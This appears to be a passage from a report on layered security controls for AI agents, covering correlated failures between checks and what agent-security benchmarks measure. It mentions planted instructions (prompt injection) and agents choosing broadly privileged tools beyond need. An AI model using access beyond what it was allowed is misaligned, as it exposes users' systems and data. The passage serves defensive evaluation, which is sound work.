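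| Attempts | Number | Missed by the gate | Missed by the payment check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's record already changed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Record correct | 950 | 50 | 50 | About 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | About 53 |

About 53 attempts get through instead of ten. If c is the share of attempts in which the shared fault defeats both layers, and q is each layer's miss rate in the remaining attempts, the share that both miss is

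c + (1 − c)q²

A third layer that reads the same record would hardly help. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would predict one success in 1,000 attempts, but the 50 attempts with a changed record would still get through. A phone call to the supplier would help, because it uses a different source.

Layers can also share an administrator, a clock, an authorisation server or an operating system. Sharing one list of permitted folders between the gate and the sandbox removes needless refusals, but one wrong entry then opens a folder in both. A shared list is still sensible for an ordinary work folder, as long as somebody tests the list and keeps keys out of the listed folders.

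### What the benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks are good for comparing models and products before a company chooses one. Each covers only part of the problem.

AgentDojo, the most common benchmark in the studies described so far, measures whether planted instructions succeed and whether the agent still completes its tasks. The 544 tasks from Yang and colleagues have no attacker and measure needless use of powerful tools. *FORTIS* (2026) also studies excess privilege under ordinary conditions. It found that models asked about several items tended to choose a tool with broad access, even when they could have used a narrow tool several times instead. Ajar also measures what a defence would allow, but it tests individual tool calls, not whether a service accepts a stolen or revoked token.

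Zhou and Zhang say the main gaps are unused permissions and failures that never occur in a successful run. They propose test environments that record every access, transfer and outside action as conditions change. For example, the environment could withdraw a permission while two agents are retrying the same purchase, or issue a token that omits one of the policy's restrictions. Each task would specify the effects the user permits rather than one correct plan, since several plans may be acceptable. The results would separate attempts the controls blocked, violations they let through, and permitted plans they wrongly refused.

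Even a benchmark like that would test a standard set-up, not the wholesaler's own keys, roles and folders. PocketOS could have chosen a coding agent that topped every public ranking and still had an unrelated file containing a token that could delete its database. The wholesaler has to find faults like that with its own tests, and should repeat them whenever it changes a model, a tool or a rule.
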